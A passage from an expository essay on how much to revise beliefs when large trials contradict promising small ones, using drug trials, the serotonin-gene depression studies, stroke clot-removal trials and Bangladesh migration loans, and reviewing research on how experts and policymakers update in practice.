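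Even randomised trials that measured important outcomes could mislead if they were small. Researchers gave 44 people with the nerve disease ALS the standard drug, with or without lithium. After 15 months, everyone on lithium was alive, while 30% of the others had died. In the phase 3 trial, which had over 200 patients and lasted 18 months, 50% of the lithium group and 59% of the placebo group were alive at the end. The lithium trials are the case most like the running example. Larger phase 2 trials could also mislead. A clotting treatment for bleeding in the brain reduced deaths in a trial of 399 patients, but in a trial of nearly 850, about 20% of patients died in every group.

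Later trials could also last longer. Bitopertin reduced some symptoms of schizophrenia in an eight-week trial of over 320 patients, but two trials that followed patients for a year or more found no significant benefit. In another case the early data were wrong. Pfizer retracted the phase 2 report on the cancer drug figitumumab after finding that researchers had counted some patients as responding without confirming that their tumours had shrunk.

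How much to revise a belief depends on why the phase 2 and phase 3 results differed. If phase 2 had no comparison group, its result was weak evidence, and anyone who discounted it at the time has little to revise. If phase 3 ran for longer, a short-term benefit may still be real. If phase 2 was retracted, its result no longer counts as evidence, so readers should return to their earlier beliefs and update only on phase 3.

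The 22 cases do not show how often promising phase 2 results fail, because FDA staff included only disappointing cases. They collected candidates from the agency's reviewers, published articles and the trade press, then chose examples to cover as many diseases, patients and products as possible. The FDA says that the report is not an analysis of success rates, and that nobody could do a rigorous one because many phase 3 trials never become public.

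The FDA quotes an estimate that roughly nine in ten drugs tested in humans are never submitted for approval. That figure includes drugs dropped at any stage, so it is not the failure rate of drugs that looked good in phase 2. Setting a prior for a new drug requires knowing how many promising phase 2 results were confirmed as well as how many were not. The FDA could have found 22 striking failures whether 30% or 90% of drugs with promising phase 2 results failed.

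## Three cases in which the larger null result meant different things

The FDA's case studies end with the disappointing trial, so they cannot show whether later evidence supported its result. In psychiatric genetics, stroke care and anti-poverty work in Bangladesh, researchers kept collecting evidence for years after the null result, so we can check what it had settled.

### A gene variant and depression after stress

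In 2003, Avshalom Caspi, Terrie Moffitt and colleagues reported that a common gene variant makes people more likely to become depressed after stressful events. The variant lies in the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that helps the brain reabsorb the signalling chemical serotonin. Everyone has two copies of this stretch of DNA, called 5-HTTLPR, and each is either short or long.

The study followed 847 people in Dunedin, New Zealand, to age 26. Among those who had four or more stressful events in the previous five years, 33% of people with a short copy became depressed, compared with 17% of people with two long copies. The short version had no direct link with depression. The claim was that it made stress more harmful, which statisticians call an interaction.

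The evidence was modest. For diagnosed depression, each short copy multiplied the effect of each stressful event on the odds by about 1.21 (interval 0.99 to 1.47, P = 0.056). Other outcomes, such as symptoms and reports from people who knew the participants well, had P values from 0.01 to 0.05. Caspi and colleagues warned that it was too early to discuss clinical uses.

#### Why the supporting studies carried little weight

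Duncan and Keller (2011), in *A Critical Review of the First 10 Years*, examined all 103 psychiatric studies of this kind published from 2000 to 2009. They cite an estimate that 95% of reported links between a hand-picked "candidate" gene and a disease were false positives, which implies that only 0.3% to 3% of the hypotheses tested were true. Interaction hypotheses were probably true even less often, because the researcher had to guess the right kind of stress as well as the right gene.

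The chance that a significant finding is real is

prior × power / [prior × power + (1 − prior) × 0.05]

Duncan and Keller think a prior of 1% and power of 10% may be realistic, in which case the chance that a significant result is true is 2%. In their optimistic case, with a prior of 5% and power of 55%, the chance is 37%. The median study had 345 people, so its power was below 10% for an effect that would count as moderate in large genetic studies.

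Many later papers reported support for the 2003 finding, and together they could have overcome a low prior. If a significant result is twice as likely when the effect is real, ten independent ones multiply the odds that it is real by about 1,000. But Duncan and Keller found signs that the published results had been selected. Of 47 tests of new interactions, 45 were significant, compared with only 10 of 37 replication attempts. The median sample size was 154 people in the successful replications and 377 in the failed ones. Larger studies are better at detecting a real effect, so they should have succeeded more often if there was one.

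Many of the supporting studies also tested something slightly different, such as hip fractures instead of stressful life events. Duncan and Keller cite simulations by Patrick Sullivan in which loose definitions of replication raised the false-positive rate as high as 96%. A result that would appear 96% of the time with no real effect can multiply the odds of a real effect by at most 1/0.96, or 1.04. Ten such results would raise a belief from 2% to only 3%.

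#### The large studies

Culverhouse, Saccone and colleagues (2018) avoided most of these problems in *Collaborative meta-analysis finds no evidence of a strong interaction*. They published their analysis plan in advance, invited groups with unpublished data, and had every group run the same computer script. The 31 datasets covered 38,802 people. For childhood maltreatment and lifetime depression, the interaction had an odds ratio of 1.05 (interval 0.91 to 1.21), according to *The serotonin theory of depression*, a review of earlier reviews. The most comparable figure in the 2003 study was about 1.39 for each step on a three-step scale of maltreatment.

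The 2003 paper had more than 8,000 citations by the time Richard Border, Matthew Keller and colleagues tested 18 candidate genes in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. Each gene had been the subject of at least ten papers on depression. *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (2019) reports no significant interaction for any variant. Childhood trauma multiplied the odds of depression by 1.66, but the interaction between trauma and 5-HTTLPR had an odds ratio of 0.99 (P = 0.92). As a set, the 18 genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes.

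Caspi and Moffitt had objected to the earlier meta-analysis, partly because small studies can measure stress and depression more carefully than large ones. Border and colleagues tested this kind of objection by simulation. They simulated effects just large enough for a study of 1,000 people to detect half the time, then assigned half of the diagnoses and half of the traumatic exposures at random. Samples as large as theirs would still have detected the effects almost every time.

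A null result from such a study is therefore very strong evidence against the effects that small studies had reported. Even if its power were only 99%, the result would be about 100 times as likely without the effect as with it. Someone who put the probability of an effect at 2%, following Duncan and Keller's arithmetic, should have lowered it to 0.02%, and an enthusiast who put it at 90% should have lowered it to about 8%.

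Tiny effects are harder to rule out. The strongest single variant in the largest genetic study of depression at the time had an odds ratio of 1.044, and detecting it reliably would take about 34,000 people. When Border and colleagues tested that study's 16 best-supported variants in their own sample, three replicated. They had expected between two and seven, because the median power was 14%. Keller said in University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist?* (2019) that depression is heritable, but through very many variants, each with a tiny effect. The serotonin variant could be one of them, but nothing distinguishes it from the rest.

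Some researchers still defend the interaction. *Time moderates the interplay between 5-HTTLPR and stress on depression risk*, a 2022 meta-analysis of 22 studies, found an odds ratio of 1.14 (interval 1.03 to 1.27). The association came from chronic stress, not acute stress. But pooling published studies brings back the selection that Culverhouse and colleagues had tried to remove. Childhood maltreatment is often a chronic stress, and their uniform analysis found no interaction with it. Small studies of the variant continue to appear, such as *Anxiety and Depression Traits Are Moderated by a Sex-Dependent Genetic Interaction* (2026), which has 271 participants and includes a warning about the winner's curse.

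### Removing clots after a stroke

Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery in the brain. The drug t-PA, given through a vein, can dissolve some clots but often fails on those in large arteries. So from the 1990s, some doctors threaded a catheter up to the clot to release the drug there or pull the clot out.

Two Interventional Management of Stroke pilots, IMS I and IMS II, tested giving t-PA through a vein, then treating any remaining clot by catheter. Each had about 80 patients and no randomised comparison group. After three months, 43% and 46% of the patients could live independently, compared with 39% of similar patients who had received t-PA alone in an earlier trial. The combined difference was about 5 points, with an uncertainty of 10 points either way from chance error alone.

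Broderick, Palesch and colleagues (2013) reported the randomised test, IMS III, in *Endovascular Therapy after Intravenous t-PA versus t-PA Alone for Stroke*. The investigators planned for 900 patients, enough to detect a difference of 10 percentage points in independence. The trial stopped after 656 because an interim analysis showed little chance of a positive result. *Recanalization and Reperfusion Therapies of Acute Ischemic Stroke* reports that 40.8% of patients were independent with the catheter treatment and 38.7% without it. After adjustment for stroke severity, the difference was 1.5 percentage points (interval −6.1 to 9.1).

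By the likelihood ratio that Perneger and Gayet-Ageron used, this result favours no effect over the planned 10-point benefit by about 10 to 1. It favours no effect over a 5-point benefit, which would matter a great deal to patients, by only 1.4 to 1. Combining it with the pilots' results, taken at face value, gives a best estimate of about 3 points, with a 25% chance that the true benefit is above 5 points and a 1% chance that it is above 10.

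#### The trials from 2015

In January 2015 a Dutch trial, MR CLEAN, reported a benefit larger than that. Four more positive trials followed within months, including ESCAPE and SWIFT PRIME, and doctors now treat the benefit as established. Some of these trials stopped early because their results looked so good, which tends to inflate estimates, but MR CLEAN ran to its planned size.

| | IMS III | MR CLEAN |
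|---|---|---|
| Patients | 656 | 500 |
| Scan had to show a blocked large artery | Only for milder strokes | For everyone |
| Devices | A mixture, mostly older types | Stent retrievers in about 80% of the catheter group |
| Typical start of catheter treatment | About 3.5 hours after the stroke | About 4.3 hours after the stroke |
| Independent at three months, with and without catheter treatment | 40.8% and 38.7% | 32.6% and 19.1% |
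| Difference in percentage points | 1.5 (−6.1 to 9.1) | 13.5 (5.9 to 21.2) |

The two differences are 12 points apart, which is 2.2 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation on its own.

One change was in the patients. IMS III accepted patients with a severity score of 10 or more without proof that a large artery was blocked, and required a scan only for scores of 8 or 9 (Vinall, 2013, *IMS III*). Some of its patients therefore had no clot that a catheter could reach, whereas everyone in MR CLEAN had one. MR CLEAN's patients did much worse on standard treatment than those in IMS III, so they had more to gain.

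Selection alone could explain the gap, but only barely. Suppose two-thirds of the patients in IMS III had a reachable clot and gained 13.5 points, while the others gained nothing. The average gain would have been 9 points, just inside the trial's confidence interval.

Devices had improved too. *Acute Ischemic Stroke* traces their development from catheters that released a drug, through early retrieval devices, to the stent retriever, a mesh tube that opens inside the clot and pulls it out. The doctors in IMS III used several methods, but few doctors had stent retrievers. The protocol also initially gave the catheter group only two-thirds of the standard t-PA dose, according to *Reperfusion Therapies of Acute Ischemic Stroke*.

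Speed also matters, but it explains less of the difference than people sometimes suggest. In IMS III, every 30-minute delay in restoring blood flow reduced a patient's chance of a good outcome. Hospitals in ESCAPE were under pressure to work fast, and 53% of the trial's catheter patients were independent at three months, compared with 29% of the others. But treatment started later in MR CLEAN than in IMS III, and MR CLEAN still found a large benefit, so speed doesn't explain the change from a null result to a positive one.

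IMS III was good evidence against adding the catheter methods of the time to t-PA for patients selected mainly by stroke severity, but weak evidence about whether quickly removing a confirmed clot from a large artery would help.

### Travel loans for seasonal work in Bangladesh

In rural northern Bangladesh, farm labourers have little work between planting and the main rice harvest, and many families go hungry. In 2008 the economists Gharad Bryan, Shyamal Chowdhury and Mushfiq Mobarak ran a randomised trial with about 1,900 households in 100 villages. They offered some households about $8.50, roughly the cost of a return bus ticket, if one member left to look for work elsewhere.

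The International Growth Centre's *Encouraging seasonal migration to mitigate the consequences of a seasonal famine* reports that households with a subsidy were 61% more likely to send a migrant, an increase of about 22 percentage points. Families with a migrant ate an extra 550 to 700 calories per person per day. Households that had received the subsidy were still more likely to send a migrant one and three years later, after it had ended. WJCT News (2019) reported that loans in a further round in 2014 raised the share of households that sent a migrant from 34% to 77%.

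The samples included thousands of households, the effect appeared in more than one round, and chance could not plausibly explain a rise of 43 points, so this was not an underpowered pilot. Correcting for the winner's curse would have lowered the estimates only slightly.

Evidence Action, a non-profit that expands programmes with good trial results, turned the idea into a programme called No Lean Season. It grew from 82 villages in 2016 to 699 in 2017, according to the National Christian Foundation, and raised $11 million to reach 160,000 households. GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, called the evidence for migration subsidies strong and made the programme one of its top charities.

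#### What the 2017 evaluation measured

Evidence Action also took part in a randomised evaluation of the programme at its new size. In late 2018 it announced that the programme "did not have the desired impact on inducing migration" and so had not raised income or consumption.

The second half of that result follows from the first. For households that receive an offer,

average gain = extra share that migrates × gain per extra migrant

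If the loans raise migration by 43 percentage points and each extra migrant's family gains 600 calories per person per day, the average gain is about 260 calories. If they raise migration by 2 points, the average gain is 12 calories, which is too small for any survey to detect, so the result would be null whether migrating helped families a lot or not at all. The 2017 evaluation was therefore strong evidence about the loans as Evidence Action's partner delivered them, but almost no evidence about whether migrating helps.

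#### Why the loans stopped working

Targeting is the best-supported explanation. Borrowers only had to say they intended to migrate, and a lender's staff have good reason to prefer people who are likely to repay. Mobarak and several colleagues later argued that the loan officers had favoured households that would have sent a migrant anyway. A loan to such a household looks like a success in the programme's records but doesn't change whether anyone migrates. Eligibility checks were also limited. GiveWell notes that in 2017 Evidence Action re-surveyed about 0.4% of households to verify its list of who qualified.

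Severe floods in northern Bangladesh in August 2017, just before the lean season, may also have changed how many people would have left without a loan. With only one evaluation, we cannot separate the effect of that year from the effect of growing so quickly. As with the obesity programmes whose larger trials dropped expert staff, the treatment was delivered differently under the same name.

The 2008, 2014 and 2017 rounds raised migration by about 22, 43 and 0 points. The average is still 22, but the spread is so wide that another round could plausibly produce anything from no effect to a doubling. Anyone predicting what the same organisation would achieve at the same scale should have given most weight to 2017.

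Evidence Action first stopped seeking funds for No Lean Season and did more research. In 2018, it ended its relationship with its local partner after a problem, so continuing would have meant rebuilding the programme. *Exited Programs* explains that Evidence Action weighed the cost of rebuilding against its other opportunities and the disappointing trial. It closed the programme in June 2019. It still describes the cost-effectiveness of migration subsidies as unclear, which is a fair reading of the evidence. A better use for the money is enough reason to stop a programme, but the 2017 evaluation did not provide the evidence needed to conclude that the idea is wrong.

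### What people could have known when the null results arrived

Little about the depression gene was news in 2019, and a reader who had to change their mind that year had mostly missed or dismissed earlier evidence. Ten years earlier, *Much Touted Depression Risk Gene May Not Add to Risk After All*, from the US National Institute of Mental Health, had summarised a meta-analysis of 14 studies that used the same definitions and methods as the original. The interaction had an odds ratio of 1.01 (interval 0.94 to 1.10), as Medscape (2009) reported. That result favours no effect over the 2003 estimate of 1.21 by more than 10,000 to 1, and over an effect half as large by about 9 to 1. Supporters could point to a larger pooled analysis from 2011 that found strong evidence for the interaction, but Duncan and Keller had shown in the same year that its smaller studies were more likely to be positive.

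Stroke doctors had a harder problem in early 2013, when IMS III and two other trials of catheter treatment reported null results. One of the other two, SYNTHESIS, did not report confirming a blocked artery before enrolment, and started catheter treatment an hour later than drug treatment, according to *Combined neurothrombectomy or thrombolysis with adjunctive delivery of 3K3A-activated protein C*. The American College of Cardiology's *Interventional Management of Stroke III* (2013) concluded that the drug t-PA should remain the first treatment, and named the mixture of catheter methods as a possible reason for IMS III's null result. According to The Hospitalist's *Answering the questions?*, Joseph Broderick, who led IMS III, pointed out that doctors no longer used the trial's most common devices much, and that trials of stent retrievers were starting.

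Such remarks are weak evidence when they come from people who already believe in a treatment. MDedge reported that IMS III recruited slowly because so many clinicians were convinced that the catheter worked. Supporters of magnesium had also blamed an earlier null result on the wrong patients and late treatment, but the MAGIC trial then met their conditions and found no benefit.

But the two cases looked different even before the new trials. The ISIS-4 subgroups that should have benefited from magnesium did not. In IMS III, patients with a confirmed blockage in a large artery had their arteries reopened more often with the catheter. Reviews disagree about whether these patients also recovered better. *Endovascular Intervention for Acute Ischemic Stroke in Light of Recent Trials* describes a clear advantage (P = 0.01), while *Reperfusion Therapies of Acute Ischemic Stroke* describes only a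 trend. Either way, doctors in 2013 had good grounds to stop routine catheter treatment outside trials and to enrol patients in the new ones, but not to be confident that those trials would succeed.

The 2018 announcement about No Lean Season made clear that the loans had not changed how many people migrated, so the null result for income was weak evidence about the effects of migration itself. It was much less clear why the loans had not changed migration. GiveWell noted that Evidence Action was doing further research and left open the possibility of recommending the programme again. Donors deciding where to give that year did not need to know the reason, because they would have been funding the programme that had just failed.

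## How researchers and policymakers revise their beliefs in practice

Researchers tend to expect too much of a small significant study, so a later failure surprises them more than it should. For their 1971 paper "Belief in the Law of Small Numbers", the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 84 people at two professional meetings to imagine that an experiment on 20 subjects had given a significant result, with an estimate 2.23 standard errors from zero. They asked how likely a separate group of 10 more subjects was to give a significant result on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the expected direction. The median answer was 85%, but a reasonable answer is about 48%.

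Suppose that the true effect is exactly what the first experiment found. With half as many subjects, the standard error is √2 times as large, so the second estimate should be about 2.23/√2 = 1.58 standard errors from zero. It has to be 1.645 to be significant, so

chance of significance = 1 − Φ(1.645 − 1.58) ≈ 47%

With a flat prior and an allowance for chance error in the first estimate, the figure is 48%, and any initial scepticism lowers it. For 85% to be right, the true effect would have to be 1.7 times the first experiment's estimate, but the winner's curse suggests that the true effect is probably smaller than that estimate.

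The same mistake makes people overreact when a small replication fails. If there is no effect, the replication has a 95% chance of failing. Someone who thinks a real effect would fail to replicate only 15% of the time will treat a failure as evidence of about 6 to 1 against the effect. The correct ratio is less than 2 to 1, because a real effect of the reported size would also fail to replicate about half the time.

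### Psychologists before and after replications

*Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) measured what researchers believed before and after real replications. Psychologists read summaries of up to three published studies, including the sample size, P value and confidence interval. For each study, they estimated the true effect and the chance that it was larger than 0.1. Twelve to 18 months later, after large multi-laboratory projects had repeated the studies, they read the new results and answered again. The analysis covers 1,096 of the 1,820 people who completed the first round.

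McDiarmid turned each person's first two answers into a normal prior and combined it with the replication's estimate, using the same updating formula as in the running example. Someone who guessed an effect of 0.25, for instance, and was 85% sure that it was above 0.1 should be only 27% sure after a replication that found 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05. These are the average results:

| Average belief that the effect is larger than 0.1 | Before | After | According to Bayes' rule |
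|---|---|---|---|
| Belief should have fallen (1,285 cases) | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| Belief should have risen (898 cases) | 68% | 80% | 97% |

The psychologists lowered their beliefs by about 60% of the amount they should have, and raised them by about 40% of the amount they should have. In the running example, the sceptic's belief in an effect above 0.1 should fall from 72% to 30%. Someone who made only 60% of that change would stop at about 47%.

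People revised their beliefs too little whether the news was good or bad, and the shortfall was larger when it was good, so attachment to the original findings doesn't seem to explain it. Among those who had rated the replication's methods before learning its result, the people most confident in the original finding were hardly more likely than others to lower their ratings afterwards. People with a greater personal stake in a finding revised slightly less than others who had started from the same belief, by about 2 percentage points for each step on a five-point scale. Expertise in bias made no difference. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about intellectual humility revised a little more.

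The benchmark is demanding because it assumes that the replication measured the same effect as the original. Suppose the person in McDiarmid's example thought the two true effects might typically differ by about 0.1. Bayes' rule would then leave them 61% sure that the original effect was above 0.1, instead of 27%. Doubts of this kind probably explain part of the gap. Among people who gave the replication the best possible ratings, beliefs that should have fallen ended at 17%, against a benchmark of 4%, so the gap was about 13 points instead of 23. These people had stated no reason to hold back but still revised their beliefs too little. They may have been reluctant to give a probability close to 0% or 100%, which would also explain why people fell short in both directions.

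### Whether policymakers notice precision

Readers can weigh a null result from a large study properly only if they notice how precise it is. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested whether 400 government officials, aid agency staff and researchers, recruited through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, do this. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a school programme on enrolment, saw invented results from two further studies, and then assigned probabilities again. The invented results included one that was, at random, well above or well below the participant's own guess. They came with a narrow confidence interval, a wide one or none.

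Vivalt and Coville calculated how far each person moved from their first guess towards the new results, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way. People moved about 0.17 further after good news than after bad news. They also distinguished too little between narrow and wide intervals, although this result was significant in only one of three versions of the analysis. The answers were noisy, and only 55% of the calculated values fell between 0 and 1. In a simulation based on the results, a typical participant who read six studies would expect an effect about 9% larger than Bayes' rule implies, and their 95% range would be 31% too narrow.

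In the running example, someone who ignored precision and gave the two studies equal weight would expect an effect of about 0.38 instead of 0.075. Vivalt and Coville also worry that people who become too certain from early, noisy studies will barely change their beliefs when a large study arrives. The officials in their sample knew less about the programmes than the researchers did, but they expected larger effects and were more certain about them. The three groups had similar biases, though, so the officials' optimism probably came from what they had seen before and not from how they handled new evidence.

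People do take some account of precision. In another part of the experiment, participants divided real money between two programmes and further research, and those who saw wide intervals gave the cash transfer programme about 8 percentage points less. Officials are also interested in evidence. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues found in *How Research Affects Policy* that Brazilian municipal officials would pay to learn research findings.

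The way a study reports its precision also matters. In a follow-up experiment with online workers, people bid tokens for the result of a study that would help them guess an effect and win a bonus:

| | Most precise study | Least precise study |
|---|---|---|
| What the result was worth by Bayes' rule | 39.8 | 4.9 |
| Average bid when told the 95% confidence interval | 22.4 | 17.4 |
| Average bid when told the sample size | 25.9 | 14.6 |

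Participants underpaid for precise studies and overpaid for imprecise ones, but their errors were somewhat smaller when they knew the sample size. They also bid more for a 99% interval than for a 95% interval from the same study, though both contain the same information. It may therefore help to report the number of participants alongside the interval when a study finds a null result.

### Eight reviewers and the magnesium trials

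Even experts in combining studies can interpret the same null result in opposite ways. *The interpretation of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* describes an experiment at McGill University with eight researchers who had all published systematic reviews. They received the magnesium trials in six packages, in order of publication. Each package included pooled results and summaries of the medical literature of the time, and the researchers had to ignore anything else they knew.

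In ten trials with 3,685 patients, the pooled odds of death were about a third lower with magnesium. Five reviewers agreed that it was beneficial, two were unsure and one disagreed. The next package of evidence brought the total to 20 trials and included ISIS-4, which had found no benefit. After reading it, again five reviewers agreed and three disagreed.

Three of the eight reviewers changed their answers, which the total does not show. One went from agreeing to disagreeing, another from unsure to disagreeing, and a third from unsure to agreeing, even though ISIS-4, the largest trial, had found no benefit. Five of the eight would have recommended magnesium before seeing ISIS-4, and four still did afterwards.

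The reviewers who still supported magnesium could cite one of the two pooled odds ratios in their package. The fixed-effect odds ratio was 1.02, but the random-effects one, which gives small trials more weight, was 0.65. The paper describes the reasons of two reviewers who doubted magnesium, both of whom had distrusted the small trials before ISIS-4 appeared. One had been almost ready to recommend magnesium but wanted one more large trial, because most of the trials were small. The other thought that the effect was unreasonably large and probably reflected publication bias. ISIS-4 settled the matter for both. Some of the supporters also mentioned the small samples, but ISIS-4 did not change their opinions.

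All eight people in the experiment read the same pages, yet they disagreed about the null result, so such disagreement doesn't require different evidence. With only eight people from one university, the experiment can't show how common each reaction is.

### Citations and guidelines after a larger study

Published papers show how researchers write about a finding after it is contradicted, which adds to what they say in surveys. Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, tracked citations to original studies of four psychological effects after large replications had found almost nothing. One case closely resembles the running example. A study of 30 people had reported that reminders of money change social attitudes, with an effect size of 0.80 (interval 0.05 to 1.54). The replication had 6,333 participants and found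 an effect size of 0.01 (interval −0.06 to 0.09).

Researchers mostly kept citing the original studies favourably after the larger null results. For a famous 1988 study of whether facial expressions affect emotions, favourable citations fell from 88% to 78% and unfavourable ones rose from none to 7%. For a 1998 study claiming that willpower runs down with use, favourable citations fell only from 79% to 77%.

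Many of these authors may not have known about the replication or may have chosen not to mention it. About 20% of the papers that cited the willpower study in 2017 also cited its replication, and the share was no higher two years later. For the facial expression study, that share rose from 13% to 41%. Of the 60 papers that cited both studies and still approved of the original, about half gave a reason. Hardwicke and colleagues collected 58 arguments defending the original from papers that cited both studies, whether or not those papers approved of it. Of these, 45 were based on differences in method or special conditions under which the effect would appear, 11 on other supporting studies, and 2 on doubts about the replicators' expertise.

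Some of these arguments may be sound. The willpower replication used a computer task from a later study, so it was a less direct test of the 1998 experiment. Citations are an imperfect measure of belief, because authors often cite a well-known paper in passing. But the pattern extends beyond these four cases. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* examined 95 replications from the Open Science Collaboration's project and found little sign that citations had adjusted to the results.

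Medical guidelines have more direct consequences. Kotani and colleagues also checked how guidelines had handled the 19 intensive care treatments that had reduced deaths in a single-centre trial. Guidelines had cited 14 of the trials. In six of these cases, they later dropped the trial or advised against the treatment, a median of nine years after first citing the trial.

The nine-year delay starts when a guideline first cited the small trial, so it includes the wait for a larger trial as well as the time guidelines took to respond to it. Guidelines recommended tight control of blood sugar in 2004, the large trial that found more deaths with it appeared in 2009, and guidelines advised against it in 2013. Guidelines also recommended early goal-directed therapy for sepsis in 2004, the three large trials appeared in 2014 and 2015, and a 2017 guideline dropped it. In these two cases, guidelines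 took two to four years to respond to the larger trials. Most of the delay came before anyone had run those trials, which is a reason for caution about recommending a treatment based on one small trial.

Guidelines still suggest the treatments from five of the single-centre trials, even though the larger trials found no difference in deaths. This can be reasonable. One of the treatments is giving fewer blood transfusions to patients with gut bleeding, and if deaths are about the same either way, it makes sense to use less blood. Guidelines did respond to the larger trial of a drug that restores heart rhythm after cardiac arrest, weakening their recommendation to a suggestion.

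### When a small revision is reasonable

A person may be right to change their mind only slightly after a null result, depending on their prior belief and on what the second study could detect. A sceptic who had already discounted the pilot's estimate from 0.70 to 0.20 has little room to lower it further. Vu and Faridani calculated that a replication the same size as the pilot should change even an enthusiast's belief only a little. McDiarmid's method accounts for both factors because its benchmark uses each person's prior and the precision of the replication. Citation counts account for neither, so they are weaker evidence that people make mistakes.

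Doubts about how well the larger study delivered the treatment are harder to judge. Suppose that someone gives the treatment a 60% chance of working after the pilot. They also think there is a 10% chance that the larger study will deliver it so badly that it can't help anyone. If the study is large enough to detect any real benefit that the treatment produces, it finds nothing either because the treatment doesn't work or because the delivery failed:

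chance of a null result = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46

chance that the treatment works, after a null result = (0.6 × 0.1) / 0.46 ≈ 13%

The null result also raises the probability of bad delivery from 10% to 0.1/0.46, or about 22%, so it is reasonable to suspect the delivery more. But the result doesn't justify near certainty that the delivery was bad, and this person's belief in the treatment has to fall from 60% to 13%. To remain 43% confident in the treatment, they would have needed to believe beforehand that the delivery was as likely to fail as to succeed. Anyone who believed that should have said so when the investigators were planning the study, since few people would pay for a trial with an even chance of failing to test the treatment.

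An objection to a larger study is less likely to be an excuse if it was raised before the results were known, because it can't be a reaction to them. Critics can raise objections when they review a replication's plan. A later objection can still be right, but it needs independent support, such as records showing that few patients received the full dose. It also helps to ask whether the same person would have raised the objection if the larger study had found a benefit.

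### Deciding beforehand what would change your mind

A stricter approach is to write down, before the larger study reports, what each possible result would lead you to believe. The updating formula makes this easy. In the running example, the sceptic and the person who took the pilot at face value would write these lists:

| Larger study's estimate | Sceptic's chance of an effect above 0.2 | Face-value reader's chance of an effect above 0.2 |
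|---|---|---|
| No result yet | 50% | 94% |
| 0.05 | 1% | 2% |
| 0.10 | 7% | 11% |
| 0.15 | 23% | 32% |
| 0.20 | 50% | 62% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 86% |

Because the two would respond so similarly to each possible result, they could sign a statement in advance that they would stop considering the treatment useful if the estimate fell below 0.1. The statement should also define a fair test, including who must deliver the treatment and how many patients must complete it, so that the investigators can check those conditions without looking at the outcome. If the study meets them, neither person can later blame the result on how the treatment was delivered.

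People seem fairly good at keeping to forecasts of their own beliefs. McDiarmid asked about half of the psychologists to predict, before the replications, what they would believe after each of six possible results. When the actual results warranted less confidence, they had predicted an average belief of 31% and ended at 28%. But Bayes' rule implied 5%, so their forecasts were too cautious. Writing down a forecast prevents someone from inventing an excuse later, but it corrects a plan to revise too little only if the forecast is calculated with Bayes' rule.

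Researchers who disagree can design a study together, which Kahneman called adversarial collaboration. He doubted that it would change the participants' views, remarking in his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration* that "People don't change their minds." Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial collaboration to critically evaluate theories of consciousness*, tested two rival theories' predictions about brain activity. The results confirmed some predictions of each theory and seriously challenged both. The team noted how hard it is to change people's minds and called for a quantitative way to combine the evidence. Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston (2023), in *Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial Collaboration*, propose such a method, which scores each side's model on a common scale by how well it predicted the data. The scores accumulate over a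 series of studies, so no single study has to be decisive.

Adversarial collaboration is still rare. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed scholars who had taken part and found that the projects were hard to start and finish. But participants thought that the method improved the research, said that it often saved time in peer review, and were keen to use it again. All of them had been willing to work with an opponent, so the survey can't show how well the method would work with researchers who would refuse.
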